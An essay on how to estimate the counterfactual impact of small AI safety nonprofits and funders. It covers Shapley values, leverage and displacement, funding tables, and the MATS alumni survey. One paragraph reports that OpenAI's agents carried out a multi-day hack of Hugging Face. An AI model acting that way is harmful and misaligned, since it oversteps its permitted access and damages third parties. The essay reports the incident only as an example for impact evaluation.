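# Assessing the counterfactual impact of small AI safety organisations

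## What it means for a small organisation to have made a difference

The counterfactual impact of an organisation is the difference between what happened and what would have happened if the organisation had not existed or had not acted. The idea matters in AI safety, the effort to reduce the chance that artificial intelligence causes serious harm, because many groups in the field are small nonprofits that seek grants by arguing that the field would have progressed less without them. Suppose a five-person nonprofit works on alignment, the part of AI safety that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. It publishes a method for detecting when a model gives deceptive answers, and within two years other research groups and two AI companies are using the method. The nonprofit's counterfactual impact depends on how much of the resulting progress would have happened without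 it.

"Small" has no official threshold. The word usually covers groups of two or three people to a few dozen, without an endowment, whose survival depends on a handful of grants. Some outgrow the category quickly. BlueDot Impact, a training organisation, grew from 6 to 20 people in six months of 2026 and plans to reach about 50 within a year, according to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a running digest of the field's funders by Manifund, a platform that also makes grants. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, reported in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) that its funding commitments for a single year had passed $30 million.

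### Output, outcome and impact

Evaluators of foreign aid have long distinguished between outputs, outcomes and impact. An output is what an organisation produces, such as a paper, a piece of software or a class of graduates. An outcome is what others do because of it. The OECD defined outcomes in 2002 as the "likely or achieved short-term and medium-term effects of an intervention's outputs" (quoted from *評価関連用語*, a 2003 bilingual reprint by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs). This definition is generous, because an organisation can count a likely effect that nobody has yet seen. Impact is the resulting change in the problem the organisation exists to address, which here is the risk from AI. For the five researchers, the published method is the output, its use by the two companies is an outcome, and the impact is any resulting reduction in the chance that a deceptive model does serious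 damage.

A newer edition of the glossary, OECD/IsDB's *Glossary of Key Terms in Evaluation and Results-Based Management for Sustainable Development* (2024), has separate entries for attribution, contribution and the counterfactual, and the three can differ. The five certainly contributed to the companies' new practice, in the sense that their work was part of how it came about. But if another group was about to publish the same method, their counterfactual impact may be close to nothing. Attributing the result to them goes further than saying they contributed, because it means assigning them a stated share of it.

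### The formula and its missing term

The basic formula is a subtraction:

**Impact = V(world with the organisation) − V(world without the organisation)**

V stands for the value of the world by the assessor's chosen measure. In AI safety that might be the probability of avoiding a catastrophe, or something more immediate, such as the number of AI companies that test their models for deception. The difference can be negative. A safety method may also make AI systems more capable, and a campaign may turn policymakers against its own cause. HM Treasury (2026) lists unintended consequences among the things an evaluator should explore, in a summary of changes to the British government's evaluation guidance. Funders of AI safety also face this problem. Manifund reports that in 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes money from a few wealthy donors, asked a panel of outside organisations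 for opinions on 30 to 35 proposed grants. The fund set up the panel for cases where the balance of good and harm was disputed.

Assessors can observe at least part of what happened with the organisation, but they have to estimate what would have happened without it. Seema Jayachandran, an economist at Princeton, writes in the Center for Global Development's *The Case for Counterfactual Thinking in Nonprofit Fundraising* (2025) that a nonprofit is therefore unlikely to get this estimate exactly right and could also manipulate it to mislead outsiders.

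Evaluators normally use a proxy for the missing term. HM Treasury's *Magenta Book Test and Learn Annex* describes the counterfactual as a group or period that the intervention did not affect, which serves as a proxy for what would have happened to those it did affect. If a government offers job training in twenty towns and withholds it in twenty similar ones, the second twenty are the proxy. The five researchers have no equivalent, because there is only one field of AI safety and its members all read the same papers, which leaves no unaffected group for comparison. (A training programme has a closer equivalent, because evaluators can follow up the applicants it rejected.) *Maradona, the Magenta Book and the counterfactual*, by the consultancy SQW, accepts a well-evidenced theory of how the effect came about as an alternative to a counterfactual. An evaluator needs one or the other because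 a change that follows an intervention does not prove that the intervention caused it.

If two organisations were both necessary for a result, each can truthfully claim all of it as its counterfactual impact. Adding their impacts together would therefore count the result twice. The Shapley value is one rule for dividing the credit between them.

### What exactly the organisation claims

"We made a difference" can mean several things, each implying something different about what would have happened without the organisation. The strongest claim is that the result would never have existed. Funders make this claim about organisations as well as papers. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026*, for example, cites a $143,000 grant in August 2023 as the initial funding for the research group Timaeus, but another donor might have funded the group some months later.

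More modest claims are that the result came sooner, which is acceleration, or that it was better than what others would have made. A little algebra puts these on one scale. Suppose the five publish at month 0 and their method stays useful until month H, when something replaces it. Without them, a rival group would have published a slightly worse version d months later. Each month of use is worth b₁ with the nonprofit's version and b₀ with the rival's. The world with the nonprofit gets b₁H, the world without it gets b₀(H − d), and the difference is

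**b₀d + (b₁ − b₀)H**

The first part is the value of having a method d months earlier, and the second is the value of having the better one for as long as it lasts. In an invented example, the method has a useful life of 60 months, a rival is 8 months behind, and the nonprofit's version is 10 per cent better than the rival's. With b₀ set at 1, the nonprofit's impact is 8 + 6 = 14 units. The method's total value is 66 units, so about a fifth of the progress is due to the nonprofit. If the rival were 30 months behind, the share would be 55 per cent. If nobody else would have found the method within its useful life, d equals H and the share is 100 per cent, so the claim that a result would never otherwise have existed is the extreme case of the claim that it came sooner.

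So the answer to the opening question ranges from a fifth to the whole depending on d, which no one observed. History offers some evidence about d. *A genealogy of AI safety*, a dataset of 323 events, 129 actors and 18 research directions from 2005 to June 2026, reports that money and research attention rarely move together and that one tends to follow the other by years. A group that opened up a direction before the money came has a stronger case for a large d than one that joined when everyone else did. The difference a lead makes also depends on how long the method stays useful. If powerful AI arrived 12 months after publication and ended the method's usefulness, a lead of 8 months would account for most of the method's value.

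Some organisations claim credit for bringing people into AI safety who would not otherwise work in it, rather than for particular results. These claims are hard to assess because of replaceability, the extent to which someone else would have done the same work or filled the same post. If a nonprofit trains a researcher who then gets a job, and the runner-up would have done the job nine-tenths as well, the employer gains only a tenth of the value of her work. A full estimate would also add what the runner-up does elsewhere and subtract what the researcher would otherwise have done. The forum essay *Do AI safety talent programmes work* distinguishes getting the right person into a role faster from finding someone who would never have entered the field, two benefits that a count of placements combines. Its only example of an organisation that comes close to checking what difference its placements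 made is the careers charity 80,000 Hours, which noted that 15 of its headhunting placements went to candidates the employer was not otherwise considering.

The last kind of claim is that a harm did not happen. The value of the work behind such a claim is the harm's size multiplied by the reduction in its probability. If the yearly chance of a disaster falls from 1 in 1,000 to 0.9 in 1,000, the benefit may be enormous, but a decade without a disaster is almost equally likely at either level of risk.

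### Three comparisons that give different answers

Even with the claim settled, "without it" is ambiguous. A historian of the field would compare what happened with what would have happened if the organisation had never existed. That gives the total difference it has made since it began, which is what most people mean when they say a group has been important.

A donor who gives $200,000 funds only what the organisation will do with the extra money, not its total impact. If its five researchers already have two years of funding and there is no one suitable to hire, her money may sit in a bank account, however good their method was. Conversely, a group that has not yet produced anything may need only one more salary to get its first result.

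In the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 round, worth $34.92 million, twelve advisers specified marginal utility functions, which state how much good each further dollar would do for a given applicant. The fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) reports a simulation of how a larger budget would be divided. Model Evaluation and Threat Research, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, would receive $220,000 of an extra $5 million, or $1.21 million of an extra $15 million. Whistleblower Netzwerk would receive nothing from the extra $5 million and $300,000 from the extra $15 million. Its zero means that the advisers, as the simulation combined their judgements, preferred other uses for the next $5 million, but it is little guide to whether the world is better for having the group in it.

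Grantmakers face a harder test, which is whether a grant does more good than the best alternative use of the same money. A grant that does good can still be a mistake if a better one went unfunded. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy and the largest funder in the field, wrote in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* that it expects to keep refusing many proposals, "even good ones", in favour of its most important bets. It also named staff time as the main limit on its growth, so the comparison has to include the hours a grant takes to investigate.

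The same logic applies to the money an organisation raises. Jayachandran compares a nonprofit that beats three qualified rivals to a $2 million government contract with one that persuades a rich person to give $1 million she would have spent on a bigger yacht. If the next-best rival does one unit of good per million dollars and the nonprofit does k units, winning the contract adds 2k − 2 units, because the rival would have done 2 with the same money. The redirected gift adds k. The contract therefore adds more only if k is greater than 2, meaning that the nonprofit is more than twice as effective as its nearest rival. Jayachandran calls that possible but a high bar, and few small AI safety groups could show that they meet it.

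### From a published method to lower risk

A theory of change is the stated chain of steps from an organisation's work to the result it wants. A central question in *Theory of Change for High Impact Research*, Effective Thesis' guide for students, is who needs to act differently for the change to happen. In the case of the five researchers, other researchers would use the published method, AI developers or governments would then change their practice, and risk would fall as a result.

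The evidence gets weaker at each step from publication to policy. A paper has a date and named authors, and anyone competent can judge its quality. Citations, downloads and replications are evidence of uptake, although a citation may be a courtesy and a company's internal use may leave no public trace. It is harder to show that the work changed a developer's practice. The developer may name the method in its safety documents without revealing what it would have used instead, and it already has commercial reasons to find out whether its models deceive customers. When a government adopts a rule, dozens of groups have usually pressed for something like it. Every step therefore requires an estimate of the formula's missing term, which is what would have happened otherwise, such as whether the researchers would have used another method or the company would have built its own.

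Uncertainty also compounds with each step between an organisation's work and its effect. Someone who is 90 per cent sure that others took up the method, 50 per cent sure that their use of it changed a developer's practice, and 30 per cent sure that the change made AI safer should be only about 13 per cent sure that all three happened. HM Treasury's *Magenta Book* recommends starting on the theory of change while a policy is still being planned, partly because doing so shows how strong the evidence is for each assumption.

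Nobody can observe the final step in the near term, although people can learn something from accidents. OpenAI's agents, for example, carried out a multi-day hack of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. The chief scientist of Redwood Research, a small technical nonprofit, helped conduct an independent investigation, according to Coefficient Giving's explanation of a new grant to Redwood of more than $70 million over two years. An outsider can confirm that the investigation took place and might later learn that a developer tightened its controls in response, but can't count the further attacks those controls prevented, because those attacks never happened. For the largest catastrophes, there are no past cases from which to estimate even a base rate.

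### The money, and who needs the answer

The funding that depends on these judgements has grown fast. Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. In September 2026 it said it was on track for over $1 billion that year, with $352 million committed in August alone. The rest of this table comes from Manifund's bulletin, updated on 1 November 2026, which draws on the funders' own statements where Manifund could find them.

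| Funder | 2025 | 2026 (expected) | Basis of the 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $351m | over $1bn | its own statement |
| OpenAI Foundation | none | $250m | Manifund's estimate; the foundation spoke in June of finalising over $130m |
| Longview Philanthropy | over $60m | $200m | its own target, since removed from its website |
| Macroscopic | $30m | up to $100m | its own plan, which covers other causes too |
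| Astralis Foundation | no figure | about $100m | its own plan, in a job advertisement |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35m | $64m | main grant round |
| Lightcone Commons | none | about $45m | its own expectation for its first round |
| Manifund | $6m | $8m | projection from ten months |

The rows in the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* add up to roughly $570 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026, including several smaller funders and using Manifund's broader count of $409 million for Coefficient Giving in 2025. Both totals are approximate because some money passes through two funders and is counted twice. The funders are also less independent than the separate rows suggest. Dustin Moskovitz is a main source of Coefficient Giving's money, and in 2026 he also paid for $29 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main round and helped to fund Lightcone Commons. A grant from one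 of the three may only replace a grant he would have funded through another. The bulletin's July 2026 edition noted that, apart from the OpenAI Foundation, the big funders had all been in the field for a long time.

Donors need an estimate of impact to choose among organisations, and most of them have less information than the large funds do. *Find funding fast*, a 2026 forum post, quotes the organisers of a public register of funding opportunities as saying that a few large funds distribute most of the money privately and that the smaller grants get the least attention. The register is meant to give donors each group's funding needs, theory of impact, references and track record. Small grants justify only limited checking. Manifund's 144 projects in 2025 received an average of about $41,000 each, and paying a researcher for three months to work out what would have happened without one of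 them could easily cost as much as the project. HM Treasury asks that evaluation be proportionate, which for grants of this size often means a few phone calls.

Grantmakers decide whether to renew, enlarge or end a grant, and they now decide quickly. Coefficient Giving approved $10 million for a new institute 12 days after the first conversation about it, and a typical grant there needs active approval from only one person besides the investigator. Founders choose between starting a group and joining one, and that choice depends on whether somebody else is about to fill the same gap.

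Job seekers need to know how replaceable they would be, and the signals they get seem to conflict. Coefficient Giving says that there are more promising projects than people to work on them. *Do AI safety talent programmes work* cites a review of the field's hiring by Weronika Żurek, who estimates that 2,000 to 2,500 fellows will graduate from research programmes in 2026 alone, and finds that the shortages are of senior mentors, experienced operators, fieldbuilders and grantmakers. Both can be right. A new graduate applying for a junior research post should probably assume that the runner-up is nearly as good, but someone who has run an organisation's finances for ten years has less reason to assume this.

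## Dividing credit when several organisations were needed

Apollo Research tests AI models for scheming, the covert pursuit of goals that their developers did not intend. It opened in May 2023 with eight people and has since grown to around forty, according to Manifund. Two training programmes can claim some credit for its founding. AI Safety Camp brings newcomers together online for three months of part-time research, and Ellen's *11th edition of AI Safety Camp* lists two founders and four employees of Apollo among its alumni. MATS is a full-time programme that pairs new researchers with experienced mentors. Apollo's chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, says in his profile on the MATS website, *Marius Hobbhahn*, that "Apollo almost certainly would not have happened without MATS". MATS repeated the sentence when it advertised its summer 2026 places.

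Both claims can be true, because Hobbhahn attended both programmes. He wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum that the Camp had influenced his decision to go deeper into AI safety, but that MATS had affected him more and the Camp was probably about fifty times cheaper. He said MATS mattered because founders need to know and trust each other, and the programme let them watch each other work before committing. One of his colleagues, an Apollo researcher, gives the Camp more weight. He wrote in a comment on *Funding case AI Safety Camp 10* that the Camp had brought him into the field and that he knew of no other formal programme that could have done so.

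Funders can also claim some of the credit. The grant record *Marius Hobbhahn* describes a $30,103 stipend in July 2022 for independent research alongside his doctorate, and names the founding of Apollo as one of the outcomes. Manifund lists the $335,000 its grantmakers gave Apollo between August and December 2023 among its best early grants. Apollo already existed by then, so this money may have helped it grow but can't have caused its founding. Manifund calls the grant less exciting than some of the others because $2 million from Coefficient Giving and the Survival and Flourishing Fund had come first.

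A similar set of organisations can claim credit for the research group Timaeus. MATS lists Timaeus's founder, Jesse Hoogland, among the notable alumni of its winter 2022–23 cohort, which Hobbhahn also attended. Hoogland might have started a similar group later without MATS, in which case the programme helped him start sooner. Manifund's claim is based on its $143,000 grant, which came two months before Timaeus announced its launch and its plan to apply singular learning theory, a branch of mathematics, to alignment.

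Manifund also says that Timaeus later "merged with Resolution" and earned a $160 million grant. Coefficient Giving confirms the figure and calls it its largest AI safety grant ever. "Merged" is a loose description, because Resolution (first called Sequent) describes itself as a new nonprofit, formed by researchers from Timaeus and from the Alignment Team of the UK government's AI Security Institute. Four of the seven people on the founding team came from Timaeus. The other three came from the institute, including Geoffrey Irving, to whom the research directors report. Coefficient Giving describes the grant as support for a new organisation under his leadership.

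Resolution was created in June 2026 and its $160 million grant was announced in July, according to Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026). *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* reports that the grant was confirmed six weeks after the first conversation. (A secondary account, NeuronFeed's *Resolution secures $160M grant to accelerate AI alignment research*, reports that $52 million of it depends on hiring and computing needs.) Manifund claims only part of the $160 million. It treats its own early grant like a shareholding and estimates that the stake would now be worth $7.6 million, a little under 5 per cent of the total. But the money Resolution has raised is an input to its work, and nobody yet knows what the work will achieve.

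### Shares that add up to too much, or to nothing

If the founding of Apollo was worth 100 units and its founder needed both MATS and the Camp, then the founder and the two programmes each have a counterfactual impact of 100, which adds up to 300. This double counting can happen even if no funder adds up the figures. Each programme may report 100 units to a different donor, and each donor will then believe that its money produced the full value of Apollo.

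The opposite happens if either programme would have been enough. The founder would have relied on the Camp if MATS had not existed, and vice versa, so each has a counterfactual impact of zero. Sempere's *Shapley values* (2019) gives the invention of calculus as an example. Newton and Leibniz arrived at it independently, so the world would still have had calculus without one of them, and on this measure neither made a difference. A funder that closed both programmes because each had zero counterfactual impact would lose all 100 units.

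Dividing each claim by the number of claimants would fix the first case, because the total would fall from 300 to 100, but not the second, where the total would still be zero.

### The Shapley value

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised a rule that handles both cases. Imagine that the participants join a project one at a time, in a random order, and that each receives whatever the result gains at the moment of joining. A participant's Shapley value is the average of that gain over every possible order. For participant *i* among *n* participants,

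**φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]**

The sum is over every group S of the other participants, including the empty group. |S| is the number of members in S, and v(S) is the value they would produce on their own. The second bracket is therefore the counterfactual difference that *i* makes when added to S, and the fraction in front of it is the proportion of orders in which exactly the members of S arrive before *i*. With only one participant, the formula reduces to ordinary counterfactual impact.

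This is the only rule that meets four conditions. Efficiency requires the shares to add up to the whole result. Symmetry requires that two participants who would add the same amount to any group get the same share. The null-player condition requires that a participant who never adds anything gets nothing. Additivity requires that a participant's share in two projects taken together equals the sum of their shares in each. The null-player condition does not follow from the other three, although Sempere suggests that it does. Splitting every result equally among everyone satisfies the other three conditions but gives a participant who adds nothing the same share as everyone else.

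Take the case in which a founder succeeds if at least one of two programmes, A and B, helps. The result is worth 100. Three participants can arrive in six orders:

| Order of arrival | Founder adds | A adds | B adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founder, A, B | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Founder, B, A | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| A, founder, B | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| B, founder, A | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| A, B, founder | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| B, A, founder | 100 | 0 | 0 |
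| **Average (Shapley value)** | **66.7** | **16.7** | **16.7** |
| **Counterfactual impact** | **100** | **0** | **0** |

In the first row, the founder arrives first and achieves nothing alone, A then makes the project possible, and B comes too late to add anything. The formula gives the same answer. Programme A adds value only to the group containing just the founder. That group's weight is 1! × 1! / 3!, or one sixth, so A's share of 100 is 16.7. The founder gets most of the credit because nobody can replace him, but the two programmes no longer get zero.

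Real cases are rarely all or nothing, but the method also works with probabilities. Suppose the founder has an 80 per cent chance of success with MATS alone, a 10 per cent chance with the Camp alone, certain success with both and no chance with neither. (These numbers are invented, though they fit Hobbhahn's view that MATS affected him more.) In percentage points, the counterfactual impacts are 100 for the founder, 90 for MATS and 20 for the Camp, a total of 210. The Shapley values are 48.3, 43.3 and 8.3, which add up to 100 apart from rounding. If the Camp costs a fiftieth as much as MATS, it is about ten times as cost-effective on the Shapley measure and about eleven times on the counterfactual one, so a donor choosing between the two programmes would make the same decision with either measure.

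Sempere applies the rule to hiring. An organisation has a post worth 100 units and seven qualified applicants who would otherwise be idle. Each applicant has a counterfactual impact of zero, because six others could do the job. With *n* applicants, the organisation adds 100 units unless it arrives first of the *n* + 1 participants, so its Shapley value is n/(n + 1) of the total. For seven applicants that is 87.5, and each applicant gets about 1.8. Sempere gives 85.71 and 2.38, which are the figures for six applicants and would add up to more than 102 with seven. The founder with two programmes is the same problem with *n* equal to 2.

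In the hiring case, an applicant's share of the credit falls as they become easier to replace, from 50 units with no rival to 16.7 with one and 8.3 with two. Most of the credit then goes to whoever created the post. This favours an organisation that opens a research position over a training programme whose graduates compete for posts that others would have filled.

### Leverage and funding displacement

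A gift can change what other donors do with their money. Leverage occurs when it draws in their money, and funding displacement when it replaces money they would have given. With two donors, the Shapley value credits each with what it would have achieved alone, plus half the difference between what they achieve together and the sum of what each would have achieved alone. This difference is positive under leverage and negative under displacement, at least when the other donor's alternative is the worse use of the money.

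Sempere illustrates leverage with an example from global health. The Against Malaria Foundation commits $1 million to bednets, which leads the Gates Foundation to add $400,000 that it would otherwise have spent on something half as good. Measured in dollars' worth of bednets, the malaria charity alone would achieve $1 million and Gates alone $200,000. Together they achieve $1.4 million, which is $200,000 more than the sum. Shapley values split this surplus equally, giving the charity $1.1 million and Gates $300,000. Their counterfactual impacts are $1.2 million and $400,000, which add up to $200,000 more than the bednets are worth. If Gates would have spent its money just as well elsewhere, there is no surplus, and the charity gets no credit for attracting that money.

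In Sempere's example of displacement, the charity again gives $1 million, but without it DFID, then the British government's aid department, would have put $500,000 into the same bednets. DFID instead spends its money on something half as good. The charity alone would achieve $1,000,000 of value and DFID alone $500,000, but together they achieve only $1,250,000. The Shapley values split the $250,000 shortfall equally, giving the charity $875,000 and DFID $375,000. This time the counterfactual impacts, $750,000 and $250,000, add up to less than the real total.

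Manifund's $335,000 gift to Apollo partly displaced the two larger funders' money if they would have covered the same costs a few months later. It was leverage if it gave donors the confidence to support Apollo when they would otherwise have funded weaker work. A grantee's accounts show who gave what and when, but not what each donor would have done if the others had not given.

The possibility of displacement also gives donors a reason to hide their plans. A large fund might think a research group should have $6 million this year, while an individual donor wants to give the same group $1 million. If she tells the fund, it gives $5 million and the group ends up with $6 million. If she waits until the fund has committed $6 million, the group ends up with $7 million. Waiting makes her look far more important to the group, although she gives the same amount either way.

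Critics of counterfactual reasoning in philanthropy often say that it encourages this sort of manoeuvre among people who want the same thing. Donors start to prefer that others give first, and each measures success by what it can claim instead of by what everyone achieved. The Shapley value removes part of the temptation, since going last earns no extra credit, but the donor may still prefer that others give first if it simply wants the group to have $7 million.

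### Whether donors who follow the rule do more good

Sempere makes the stronger claim that agents who each maximise their Shapley value per dollar will together maximise the total good per dollar. In his example, which he credits to Rohin Shah, Alice and Bob have $1,000 each. Project P costs $2,000 and produces 15 units of value. Projects Q and R cost $1,000 each and produce 10 units each. If both donors fund P, each has a counterfactual impact of 15, because P fails without either of them. If one funds Q and the other funds R, each has a counterfactual impact of only 10, but the total is 20 units instead of 15. Donors who compare counterfactual impact will therefore choose P, while donors who compare Shapley values will choose Q and R, because each donor's Shapley value is 10 for those projects and 7.5 for P.

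The example shows that counterfactual impact can mislead people who plan together, but whether it does depends on what each expects the other to do. If Alice expects Bob to fund Q, her $1,000 achieves nothing at P and 10 units at R, so she too will choose well.

Sempere supports the general claim with an informal proof that treats each dollar as a separate agent, but the claim fails in at least some cases. Suppose three research groups could each attempt the same safety problem by different methods, and each has an independent 50 per cent chance of solving it. A solution is worth 8 units, a second solution adds nothing, and any group that stays out can do other work worth 2 units. If all three attempt the problem, the chance that at least one succeeds is seven in eight, so the expected value is 7 units. Each group's Shapley value is a third of that, or about 2.33 units, which is more than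 the 2 units it could produce elsewhere, so all three go ahead. But if only two groups attempted the problem, their work would be worth 6 units and the third group's other work would bring the total to 8, so the credit rule leads one group too many to attempt the problem.

Counterfactual reasoning can do worse in the same case. A group that assumes the other two will go ahead calculates that joining them would raise the expected value from 6 to 7, a gain of 1, which is less than the 2 units it could produce elsewhere. If all three reason this way, they all work elsewhere and the total is 6. Each group correctly estimated what a third attempt would add, but wrongly assumed that the other two would go ahead. If the groups shared their plans, they could reach 8 by agreeing that one of them would work elsewhere, without needing a formula for credit.

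The most serious objection to using Shapley values for decisions is that they can mislead a donor when other people have already made their choices. In Alice's case, suppose Bob has already given his $1,000 to P and can't get it back. Her money would now produce 15 units at P or 10 at Q. If she goes by her share of the result, which is 7.5 at P and 10 at Q, she chooses Q and the world loses 5 units. A donor deciding where to give should consider the difference her donation makes rather than her fair share of the credit.

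Defenders of the Shapley value have a good answer to this case. Bob has no decision left to make, so he should be treated as part of the fixed circumstances rather than as a participant. Alice is then the only participant, so her Shapley value equals her counterfactual impact, and she funds P. Defenders also point out that donors interact every year. If Bob learns that Alice always completes half-funded projects, he can direct her money by funding his favourite project first, so his decisions respond to hers even when he has formally committed himself.

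Whether a donor can treat other funders' decisions as fixed depends on her size. Someone who gives a small group $5,000 usually can, and she should ask what her $5,000 will add. Coefficient Giving is large enough for other donors to plan around it. Its habits affect what they give next year, so a calculation that treats their gifts as fixed will be wrong. A funder that pays for work after its results are known (retroactive funding) has one sum to distribute, so it needs shares of credit that add up to the whole, which the Shapley value provides.

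### Who counts as one participant

Shapley values depend on how an assessor divides people into participants. If the founder in the table could have used either programme, A and B together get 33.3 of the 100 units. If they merged, the merged programme would be necessary and would get 50, even though nobody's work had changed. Replaceable organisations therefore have an incentive to merge. If the founder needed both programmes, A and B would have an incentive to stay separate, because together they would get 66.7 units as separate organisations and only 50 if they merged.

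The effect is large enough to change a funding decision. In another of Sempere's examples, an Indian state of 10 million people spends $60 million to vaccinate 30 per cent of them, and a nonprofit raises that to 35 per cent by spending $100,000 on reminders. If the assessor counts the government as one participant, the nonprofit gets half the credit for the extra 500,000 vaccinations, at a cost of 40 cents per credited vaccination. If the assessor counts it as ten separate bodies, all of them necessary, the nonprofit gets an eleventh of the credit and the cost rises to $2.20, even though the spending and the number of people vaccinated are the same.

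The evaluator must also choose whom to count as participants, and whether to count them as teams or individuals. Suppose the new organisation needed every participant, so that each gets an equal share of the credit. If the participants are Timaeus and the institute's Alignment Team, Timaeus gets half. If they are the seven members of the founding team, the four from Timaeus get four sevenths. If Coefficient Giving joins the two teams as a third participant, Timaeus gets a third. The founders' mathematics teachers were perhaps necessary too, and the formula has no rule for excluding them.

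Shapley values divide credit among all the parties that were needed, which makes it risky to compare cost-effectiveness across fields. If four parties are all needed to save a life, each one's Shapley cost per life is four times its counterfactual cost, and with a hundred needed parties it is a hundred times as high. An organisation that switched to Shapley values while its rivals kept reporting counterfactual impact would look worse even if its work had not changed. A comparison is fair only if the assessor decides who counts as a participant in the same way for every organisation.

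The formula also doesn't account for effort. Someone who introduced two co-founders over lunch gets as large a share as a programme that trained them for months, if the two would never have met otherwise. This may seem unfair when awarding a prize. It matters less to a donor, who can compare each share with its cost and see that the introduction cost little.

### Groups that never existed

To calculate a Shapley value, an assessor needs v(S) for every possible group of participants. Three participants can form eight groups, counting the empty one, and ten can form 1,024. At least five parties have some claim to credit for Apollo's founding or early growth: the founders, the two programmes, the funder of Hobbhahn's stipend, and the donors who gave the first millions. These five can form 32 groups. The assessor can observe the result for only one, the group of all five, and has to guess at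 nearly all the others.

Different guesses about which programmes were needed lead to very different shares. If the credit is divided among only the founder, MATS and the Camp, MATS gets 16.7 units if either programme would have been enough, 33.3 if both were necessary, and 50 if the founder needed MATS and the Camp made no difference. Hobbhahn's statement supports the two higher figures, but his remark that the Camp influenced him doesn't settle which of the two is right. An honest assessor would report the range and the account of events behind each end.

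Côté and Steuwer (2022), in *Better vaguely right than precisely wrong in effective altruism*, argue that the missing values are a problem for charity evaluation in general. Both philosophers sympathise with effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence to work out how to do the most good, but they object to a method they call myopic marginalism. An evaluator using this method divides a charity's past benefits by its past costs, or compares the latest change in each, and assumes that the next dollar will do about as much good as the last. The assumption is reasonable for bednets, because each extra net does about as much good as the one before.

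Judging each contribution by what it adds on its own fails when benefits are lumpy, meaning that they arrive all at once when an effort passes some threshold. Côté and Steuwer imagine a farmer who needs to clear lumps of hardened magma from her field, each of which takes two people to lift. The first worker she hires lifts nothing. If she concludes that a second would lift nothing either, she hires no one else and the field is never cleared. Footbinding in China had lasted a thousand years, but it ended within a generation once a large enough minority of families had given it up. A campaigner who persuaded one of the first families would have seemed to achieve nothing, while one who persuaded the last family needed to reach that threshold would have seemed to end the practice alone.

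Côté and Steuwer accept that the Shapley value would solve the problem in principle. It works for the farmer, who knows that each lump takes two people, but not for a campaign against a harmful custom, because nobody knows in advance how many families must change their minds. They allow some exceptions, such as a water treatment plant, which is useless until its fixed costs are paid, because an engineer can estimate those costs. Much of AI safety looks more like the campaign. A group pressing for a law may have no visible results for five years and then succeed, and a research agenda may need several ideas from different people before any of the ideas is useful.

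Côté and Steuwer reject the reply that donors should prefer charities with proven results and leave the others until they have some. They argue that reason permits this caution about uncertainty but doesn't require it, so an evaluator can't tell a less cautious donor that she is making a mistake. They also point out that a test which nearly always misses one type of success can't show that organisations pursuing it are worse. If a method registers nothing until a campaign wins, a low score in the fourth year of an unfinished campaign reflects how the method works rather than how good the organisation is.

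A better defence of marginal reasoning is that lumpy returns are a problem only for donors who extrapolate from past returns. Suppose a campaign will succeed once total spending reaches an unknown threshold, equally likely to be anywhere up to $10 million, and success is worth 1,000 units. The first $100,000 has a 1 in 100 chance of crossing the threshold, so its expected value is 10 units. If $5 million has been spent without success, the threshold must lie in the remaining $5 million, so the next $100,000 has a 1 in 50 chance and an expected value of 20 units. The value of the next gift has doubled even though past returns are zero. A donor can therefore reason at the margin if she estimates the chance that her gift will cross the threshold.

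That estimate still depends on a view about where the threshold lies, which in the example was simply an assumption. If she also thinks that perhaps no amount of money would be enough, five years of failure should make her think this more likely, and the two effects work against each other. Côté and Steuwer expect guesses of this kind to be unreliable and expensive, because past cases are few and people disagree about which are similar enough to count. They conclude that evaluators should admit that their best methods distinguish between good charities less sharply than donors would like.

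## Surveys and career records of people who were trained

Most of the published evidence on whether small AI safety organisations make a difference comes from training programmes, because people are easier to count and follow than ideas. MATS knows whom it admitted and when, and can survey them a year later. Outsiders can check much of what they report, because researchers list their employers online and put their names on papers. A research group has no list of the people who read its work, let alone of those who changed their plans because of it.

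Surveys are also cheap. In *The Impact Sector is Confusing Satisfaction with Impact*, Taborda Burgos, Bouchot and Hansen (2026) accept that more rigorous evaluations often take more time and money than development organisations can spare, and that surveys give participants a voice. But they object that the sector has come to treat satisfaction as impact. AI safety programmes that report a counterfactual do better by asking alumni what would have happened without the programme. Alumni can only guess at the answer, however, and many are grateful for the programme, which could bias their guesses.

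### The MATS alumni survey

In 2024, MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programmes, which ran from the winter of 2021–22 to the summer of 2023. It received 72 replies, a response rate of 46 per cent. Among respondents, 49 per cent had jobs or internships in alignment or control (keeping AI systems from doing harm even if they are misaligned), and another 29 per cent were doing alignment research independently. Since starting MATS, 68 per cent had published alignment research, most commonly as posts on LessWrong, an online forum where much of the field's informal research appears.

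The survey's main counterfactual finding is that 78 per cent of respondents said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS. This can hardly be a share of all 72 respondents, because only about 49 of them had published anything. If it is a share of those 49, about 38 people credited MATS in this way, or 53 per cent of respondents and 24 per cent of all alumni.

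Pooling the two answers also makes the figure look stronger than it is. Someone who says that a paper "possibly" would not have happened may think it would most likely have appeared anyway. Suppose, for illustration, that "possibly" means a 25 per cent chance that MATS was necessary and "probably" means a 75 per cent chance. The expected share of published alumni who needed MATS would then be between 19 per cent, if all 38 people answered "possibly", and 58 per cent, if they all answered "probably". On these weights, the headline figure of 78 per cent overstates the programme's effect by at least a third, even if every respondent judged their own case correctly.

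MATS also asked alumni whether the programme had sped up or improved their publications. Ten per cent said that it had brought a publication forward by more than six months, 14 per cent said one to six months, and 8 per cent said that it had made the publication much better. In a comment on Holton and Yagudin's assessment of AI Safety Camp, MATS wrote that it sees acceleration as a large part of its impact. The survey figures are low for such a programme, but they don't refute that claim, because alumni who think a paper would never have appeared without the programme have little reason to add that it came sooner.

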